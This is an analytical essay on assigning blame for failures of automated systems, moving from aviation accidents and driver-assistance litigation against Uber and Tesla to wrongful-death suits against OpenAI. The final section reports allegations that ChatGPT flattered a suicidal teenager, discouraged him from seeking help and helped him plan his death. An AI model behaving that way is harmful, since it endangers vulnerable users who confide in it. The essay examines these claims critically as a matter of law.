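### When the design of the cockpit causes the pilot's error

Official findings of pilot error often leave out why the pilot made the mistake. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. Federal investigators named the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank as the probable cause. They also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly, and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used.

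Research during the Second World War explained such mistakes better. The example of the bomber levers in Wentworth's argument about product liability comes from the work of Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Forces. Pilots of the B-17 bomber and several other aircraft kept confusing the two levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and its crews did not make the mistake. This is strong evidence that carelessness was not the cause, because there is no reason to think C-47 crews were more careful than the others.

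In 1947 two other psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, published an analysis of 460 accounts of "pilot error" in using cockpit controls. In about half of them, the pilot had confused one control with another. Fitts and Jones concluded that better design could prevent most of the errors. US rules now require the landing-gear lever on an airliner to have a wheel-shaped knob.

Courts did not always accept this. *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) arose after a passenger aircraft crashed into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot unknowingly by knocking an unguarded switch. The manufacturer, Bendix, won because its manual warned that this could happen. But people who knock a switch by accident are not ignoring a warning, and in *Klopp* New Mexico's supreme court later rejected this kind of reliance on warnings.

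### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea of the liability sponge. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish is mainly concerned with how the public assigns blame, but she thinks public perceptions also influence official reports and the law.

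One of her main examples is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. France's air-accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

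The flight computers also switched from *normal law*, in which they override any command that would stall the aircraft, to *alternate law*, which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls raised it. The aircraft climbed, stalled and began to fall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back after a minute and a half, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings went wrong.

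The cockpit made the crew's task harder. It did not display the angle at which the wings met the air. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of that angle as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning could therefore fall silent when the stall was at its worst, and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two control sticks, Elish adds, gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

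The blocked probes clearly failed, while the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. The stall warning also worked as designed, but a pilot could reasonably expect it to continue for as long as the aircraft was stalling, so it failed when judged by the user's expectations.

The BEA's investigations are not meant to apportion blame, but five of the six events in its summary of the causes of the Air France Flight 447 crash are things the crew did or failed to do. The BEA then explains why. The copilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, and no display clearly showed that the airspeeds conflicted. Guidance bars on their screens may even have made their inputs seem correct. The wider safety model relied on a surprised crew keeping control and quickly finding the right procedure. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had started to replace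 the probes, modifying the first aircraft two days before the crash.

The moral crumple zone describes the news coverage well. Elish quotes a CNN story that opened with the pilots' confusion and mentioned the known problem with the probes only in its second half. The concept fits the BEA's report less well, since the investigators also made 41 safety recommendations on matters such as training, cockpit displays and supervision of airlines. The pilots' control was not physically limited either. The engines responded to their commands and the aircraft was recoverable for part of the fall, but the pilots did not understand the situation.

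Elish makes a better argument about certification, which is that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Once it has done so, anything that goes wrong looks like the pilot's failure, even if almost any crew would have struggled with the handover. A system can therefore perform to specification and still contribute to an accident.

But the concept of a moral crumple zone can't settle who deserves the blame, because it applies only if people have blamed the operator too much, which somebody has to establish first. Elish accepts that not every automated system has one. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians typed a certain series of commands quickly, a software error made the machine deliver radiation while its display showed that it had not. The press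 blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer.

Establishing legal responsibility for flight 447 took much longer. French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but a higher court sent it to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. It accepted that they had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

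The Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) reversed the acquittal of Airbus and Air France on 21 May and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. Its summary of their faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), criticises Airbus for underrating the danger of iced probes, for not telling airlines enough about it, and for a display that did not explain the cause of the failure. It also says Airbus should have introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident. It faults Air France for not training its pilots for the situation and for making too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

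AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That fits awkwardly with the court's own summary, which describes each company's contribution as certain but indirect. The pilots' handling of the controls was the more direct cause. The ruling makes better sense as a judgement about blame. On that reading, the pilots helped to cause the crash but were not at fault because nobody had prepared them for it.

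The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of revenue. Both said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 conclusions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sensor failures made the automation disconnect on flight 447, but on the Boeing 737 MAX a faulty sensor made it intervene. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight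 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that pilots already had a checklist for unwanted movements of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. Following it meant switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. This was a serious argument, because another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft a day earlier and saved the flight by switching off the motor. But that crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and neither crew knew the software existed.

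By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. But they couldn't then move the stabiliser with the backup hand wheel, because the forces on the tail were too great at that speed.

The explanation moved from the pilots to the design and to what Boeing had disclosed. Ethiopian investigators judged Boeing's training for MAX pilots inadequate, according to a headline in Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026). In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS. A jury acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, which revived the case against it. *Boeing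 se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that a judge dropped the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed.

Boeing has settled the vast majority of the families' claims on undisclosed terms. Two that went to trial over the Ethiopian crash ended in awards of $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). The widow in the second case, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had wanted a jury's verdict rather than a settlement. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that she heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in open court.

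Boeing has paid billions of dollars without a criminal conviction, while Airbus and Air France were convicted but received trivial fines. In both cases the manufacturer had to answer for what it had failed to tell pilots, and the pilot-in-command rule did not protect it.

### What a user needs before blame is fair

These accidents suggest that it is fair to blame people for failing to stop an automated system only if they knew how it could go wrong, had time to act, and had a working override. These requirements are a practical form of the knowledge and control conditions for moral blame. The army pilot in *Brouse* met all three. The copilots of flight 447 had working controls and a few minutes, but very little relevant training. The Lion Air crew did not know about the software they were trying to counteract, and the Ethiopian crew had no override they could use at that speed.

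An ordinary chatbot user has plenty of time and can easily override the system. The tenant with the mouldy bathroom did not have to act within three seconds and could have ignored the assistant's answer, but her knowledge was limited. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft they fly, and a failing autopilot usually sets off an alarm or moves the aircraft off course. A chatbot's wrong answer looks just like a right one, so a user who has time to check it may see no reason to. In the tenant's case, the labels on her bottles gave her a reason to check.

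Drivers who rely on systems such as Tesla's Autopilot may have only seconds to take over, and they lack a pilot's training. People who use AI agents are also in a weaker position than pilots. An agent can act while its user is asleep, like the one that turned on the stove, and a stop button can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. A developer can give users more time by making the agent ask before any step they can't undo. If it also asks about trivial steps, users will learn to approve everything, much as pilots learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

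Employers can also take away the time a person needs. A benefits office might have a clerk approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift. The clerk has final authority over each one, as a pilot in command does, but only 72 seconds to use it. If a wrong refusal gets through, the blame belongs mainly to whoever set the pace, unless the error was obvious, even though the office can truthfully say that a person approved it.

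## Driver assistance in cars: how courts and the public divide blame

Courts had to decide who is responsible for a car's automation long before cars could steer themselves. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld the conviction of Milton Packin, whom a trooper's radar had caught driving at 69 miles an hour in a 50-mile zone. Packin testified that he had set his newly repaired cruise control to 50, that the car "took off", and that he had not been watching the speedometer. He argued that he was not "driving" because the device controlled the speed, though he could have slowed the car by touching the brake. The court held that a motorist who hands control to an automatic device is still driving, and stays responsible if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist.

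Keith Baker was driving at 77 mph in a 55-mph zone in Kansas after his cruise control stuck in the "accelerate" position. He said he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes, without immediate success. In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas held that none of this was a defence. Speeding was an absolute liability offence, so the prosecution did not have to prove that he meant to speed. Baker argued instead that his speeding was not a voluntary act, but the court answered that he had voluntarily switched on the cruise control.

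Both courts distinguished these cases from a Minnesota case in which a driver escaped conviction for running a flashing red light because his brakes had failed without warning. The Kansas court reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential to a car, whereas a driver chooses to delegate part of the job to cruise control. A driver who makes that choice bears the risk that the device will fail.

This reasoning fits Packin's case, because he had stopped checking his speed. It is harsher on Baker, who tried three ways of switching off the cruise control, although the court noted that he managed to stop when the police told him to. Baker had to pay only $10 and costs as his sentence. Neither court decided who would have been liable if the car had hit somebody. A driver can be guilty of speeding while the maker of a defective cruise control is liable for the resulting injuries.

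### Assistance that needs a supervisor and automation that does not

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), an industry body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot in 2019, can steer and control speed simultaneously, but the driver must always watch the road and respond to hazards. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody has to take over while the car stays within those conditions. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could.

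A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as types of road, weather and times of day. Many Level 2 cars let the driver switch the system on outside its domain, because SAE guidance left that decision to the driver.

The reasoning in *Packin* applies easily to Level 2, where the driver delegates steering and speed but still has a duty to supervise. It doesn't apply to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who had no driving task to delegate and may not have access to a brake. Test cars are harder to classify because a company may be paying someone to supervise a car that it is developing to work without a driver.

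### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

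The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements with each switch, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to keep the car from reacting to false alarms.

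Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Some months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it seldom checked recordings to see how attentive its safety drivers were. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

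The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

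In the terms used for the mould case, this was both misuse and failure. Vasquez neglected a condition of using the system, and the car did not brake for a person it had detected, as a reasonable user would expect a self-driving car to do. The criminal law dealt only with the misuse. That is defensible because watching the road was Vasquez's job and she had a working brake. But Uber employed her because it knew its system would make mistakes, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed she had stopped watching.

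### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the driver's mistakes

Unlike Vasquez, who was an employee on a test, George McGee was an ordinary customer. He had owned his Tesla Model S for about three months when he drove it through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

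Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. The car kept steering, and the dashboard had shown him a message that the cruise control would not brake. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and he told the emergency operator that he "wasn't looking."

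McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. A car going 62 miles an hour covers that distance in 11 seconds, so an attentive driver could easily have stopped. He also accepted that he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on, and that Autopilot did not stop for stop signs.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the case against the design

The victims' side argued that Tesla's design had encouraged McGee's inattention. Its case had three parts.

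The first concerned where Autopilot could operate. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. Autosteer still worked on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with roadside parking and pedestrians. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Cadillac's Super Cruise already did this with *geofencing*, which uses a digital map to limit where a feature will switch on.

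The second part was about monitoring. Autopilot locks a driver out for the rest of a trip after repeated signs of inattention, which the order calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often cleared one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

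The last part was about braking and warnings. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away.

Tesla (2025) answered each point in a motion after the trial. It argued that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and that only the Cadillac had geofencing, which it needed because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, Tesla said, so nothing should have triggered the monitoring system. It said the car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for future features but cannot brake or steer. It also said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances, and that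 braking for objects outside the lane would have led to false alarms that caused other accidents.

Bloom dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect. She also dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because there was no evidence that the victims had relied on anything Tesla said. But she let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. She wrote that an injury can have several proximate causes, so McGee's carelessness did not by itself clear Tesla.

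She also distinguished what McGee knew, that he was responsible for the car, from what he may not have known, that it would fail to prevent a crash if he looked away. He thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid collisions. Tesla's publicity might have given other drivers the same idea, although in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

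Causation is the weakest part of the case against Tesla. People drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Geofencing would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. The strikeouts are stronger evidence of a bad design, because they concern this driver rather than drivers in general. Tesla and the moulding-machine manufacturer in *Robinson* both had information that a particular customer kept defeating a safeguard, but only Tesla could have changed the safeguard after the sale. One of the plaintiffs' experts suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Under that rule, McGee would probably have been without Autosteer for much of his three months.

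### What the jury awarded and what Tesla may pay

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter. The sum is:

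- Tesla's share of the compensation: 33% × $129 million = $42.57 million
- punitive damages: $200 million
- total: $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million

McGee's share would be $86.43 million, but Reuters (2025) reported that he was not a defendant and does not have to pay it under this verdict. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). He may therefore pay far less than the party with one-third of the fault, even though his own share was two-thirds.

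The division of fault also determined only a small part of the damages against Tesla, because 82% of them are punitive and depended on Tesla's conduct rather than its share of the fault. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in cases about car design the standard is a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom thought a jury could find this because Tesla had ignored the NTSB's recommendation despite having the technology to follow it. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*. Bloom considered the evidence in *Benavides* much fuller, but the earlier decision gives Tesla a serious argument on appeal.

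Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then moved to a federal appeals court, which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked on 9 July to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports.

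Such a limit would matter only if the court applied it to Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the jury's award, but three times $42.57 million is $127.71 million. Tesla wants no punitive damages at all. Its fallback arguments would produce these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
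| The verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| The same limit, with the plaintiffs' total losses cut to $69 million | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |

Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. One concerned a February 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot, travelling at about 70 miles an hour, hit a fire engine parked across a motorway, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. Tesla settled on confidential terms shortly before a jury could hear the case, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had allowed claims that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements misled buyers. Settlements like this compensate some victims, but they leave few verdicts that show how juries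 divide blame.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments, unlike trials, can vary one fact at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to consider hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in and override. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine filled each role.

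In stories where only one driver made a mistake, such as overriding a safe course and steering into the pedestrian, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules would regulate it better.

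This partly supports the moral crumple zone, Elish's idea that a human operator absorbs blame for a system they barely controlled. But the human in the stories had made a real mistake, so some blame was fair. Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing Elish's idea in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent a crash, but still blamed mainly the driver. That conflicts with the control condition for moral blame, under which people are blameworthy only if they had a practical chance to do otherwise.

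Research on medical AI suggests that a system's advice can add to its user's blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged it. Half did if the AI had missed it too, only slightly fewer than when the radiologist had used no AI. The experiment measured only the radiologist's liability, so it cannot show whether jurors would have shifted blame to the AI's developer.

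The jury in *Benavides* also gave the human the larger share of the blame. McGee had a working brake and 11 seconds to use it, so the verdict isn't good evidence of a moral crumple zone. The jury wasn't lenient on the manufacturer either, though Awad and colleagues had feared juries would be. Jurors had spent weeks hearing what Tesla knew about its drivers and had told the public, whereas participants in an experiment read a short story about a car that made a mistake. Evidence about the company may change how people divide blame, but one verdict can't establish that. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes more narrowly that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

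### Can a person supervise a system that is usually right?

Selbst's doubts about negligence and AI apply to supervision generally. He points out that a system's particular errors are hard to predict and that human attention and reaction times limit what anyone can catch. A court that holds a supervisor liable for missing an error no ordinary person could have caught requires more than people can do.

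Improving a driver-assistance system can make it harder to supervise. Suppose an assisted car needs correction once every 5,000 miles, and its owner commutes 100 miles a day. The owner will go ten working weeks between corrections, and has to be as alert on the fiftieth day as on the first. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the interval grows to about two years. The driver will face fewer dangerous moments but will be less ready for each one.

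The same problem affects people who approve decisions made by software. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such tools. He found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable. An agency that buys such a tool should therefore have to show that its staff can catch the tool's errors, for instance by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many they find.

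There is still a good case for keeping a duty on drivers. McGee did not need to understand Autopilot to see a stop sign. The parties agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Public safety, the court's reason in *Packin*, also favours a rule that drivers keep their legal duties when they switch on a device.

Some crashes are hard to attribute to anything but the driver's actions. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20%, which left Autopilot engaged.

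Tesla also argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that manufacturers will abandon useful features if they have to pay whenever this happens. That would be a strong objection to making manufacturers pay for every crash, but it is weaker against the changes the plaintiffs proposed, since a longer lockout after repeated warnings would leave the feature available to drivers who pay attention.

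The driver and the manufacturer can both have a duty, as in the case where the jury split the blame 67–33. Requiring a driver to look at the road is reasonable, but expecting them to notice within a second that the software has misjudged an obstacle is much less so. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to watch the road also has to respond when its own records show that a driver isn't watching.

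## Chatbots: when the developer says the user broke the rules

In *Benavides*, Tesla relied on what its customer had done behind the wheel. A chatbot's developer can also rely on a contract, because users agree when they sign up to terms of use that forbid many things. OpenAI did so after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued the company that August, and OpenAI answered in November that he had misused its chatbot, ChatGPT.

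No jury has heard the case, so most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the two sides' accounts.

### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI answered

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for the wrongful death of their teenage son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say Adam first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and gradually came to confide in it. They allege that it later discouraged him from seeking help and helped him plan his death.

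Their main argument is that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They claim that OpenAI put engagement above safety, and that ChatGPT built a relationship with Adam while "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The larger number is weaker evidence than it seems, since it would presumably include any message urging him to call a crisis line.

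In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (Yang, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed other people for failing to respond to his distress, and said that GPT-4o, the model he used, had passed thorough mental-health testing before release. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objected that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats without context.

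### The coordinated cases in California

A ruling on the misuse defence would now affect many families. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), so that one judge can handle the questions they share. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put all twelve on hold until the courts assigned that judge. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it.

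The plaintiffs who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court*. In four, the families allege that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs blame features of ChatGPT including its memory of intimate details, its human-like manner and its *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

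Plaintiffs have some evidence that OpenAI controls how sycophantic its models are. In 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Elizabeth Mall, who is suing OpenAI in Florida over a shooting, cites this episode in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). The update was released on 25 April 2025, after Adam's death and after the shooting, so it cannot have influenced either. The episode still helps to show that a less agreeable, and arguably safer, design was possible.

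In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who is now in charge, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither his order nor Murphy's decides whether anyone misused ChatGPT or whether its design was defective.

More suits have followed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes five new private complaints. One family in the San Francisco litigation lives in Lebanon. The father, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, spoke about his son's use of ChatGPT in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

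### The misuse defence as an argument

In full, the misuse defence in *Raine* would run like this:

1. The terms of use forbade using ChatGPT as Adam did.
2. Adam broke those terms.
3. OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen this use.
4. Adam's breach of the terms, and not ChatGPT's design, caused his death.
5. OpenAI is therefore not liable.

OpenAI argued that misuse had caused the harm "in whole or in part", which allows the weaker conclusion that Adam's conduct was one of several causes and should reduce the damages. California courts apply comparative fault to product claims, so this argument could succeed even if OpenAI should have expected the misuse.

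The full misuse defense is much harder to prove. Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm.

### Can terms of use define misuse?

OpenAI cited its rules that people under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use ChatGPT, that nobody may use it for suicide or self-harm, and that nobody may bypass its safeguards. OpenAI wrote these rules, so it in effect decided what counts as misuse.

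OpenAI's rule on self-harm must be narrower than it looks. The company trained ChatGPT to refer people who mention suicide to a crisis line, so it expects suicidal people to use ChatGPT and can't sensibly treat all of them as rule-breakers. The rule probably covers people who want help carrying out a suicide, but the same person may ask for that help and for comfort in one long conversation.

OpenAI's instructions to the model may also have conflicted with its terms of use. The Raines allege that the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for ChatGPT's behaviour, required GPT-4o to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they intended. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If the allegation is right, OpenAI's terms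 forbade a use that its Model Spec made easier, much like a provider whose marketing promotes a use that its terms exclude.

A contract can't settle who is liable for an injury. OpenAI pointed to a clause under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, such a clause does not bar an otherwise valid claim for an injury caused by a new product. Otherwise, any manufacturer could avoid product liability by printing the clause on the box. American law also generally lets minors cancel the contracts they make.

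### Can a minor in crisis misuse a product?

Adam probably misused ChatGPT, in the neutral sense of the word. He broke the age rule if no parent or guardian had consented. His parents say he could easily get past ChatGPT's warnings, which supports OpenAI's claim that he broke the rule against bypassing safeguards.

The age rule explains little about Adam's death, though. The users who died at 23, 26 and 48 did not need parental consent. Asking his parents for consent might have led them to supervise him, but OpenAI introduced its parental controls only after his death.

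Breaking the developer's rules does not make a suicidal teenager blameworthy, because he may have had very little control over what he did. Negligence law makes some allowance for this. Courts compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age and experience. Some courts have also refused to treat a psychiatric patient's self-harm as his own fault when a hospital had a duty to prevent it.

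OpenAI may owe its users much less than a hospital owes its patients. But it built safeguards for people in crisis, and it would be strange to hold a crisis against a user those safeguards were meant to protect. A jury could accept that Adam broke the rules and still assign him no fault.

### Does a ban show that the developer foresaw the use?

The ban on using ChatGPT for suicide is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI had thought of it, because companies don't usually forbid things they have never imagined. The crisis-line messages are good evidence too, and so is the number of users. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If only one in 100,000 of them talked about suicide in a given week, that would be 7,000 people.

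OpenAI could reply that a long list of banned uses shows only thorough legal drafting. It could also define the use more narrowly and argue that nobody could have foreseen a user continuing after more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

This narrower description has the same weakness as the developer's account of the stove fire. If the missing precaution was a stronger safeguard, OpenAI only needed to foresee that some suicidal users would get past the existing one, and its rule against bypassing safeguards suggests it expected people to try.

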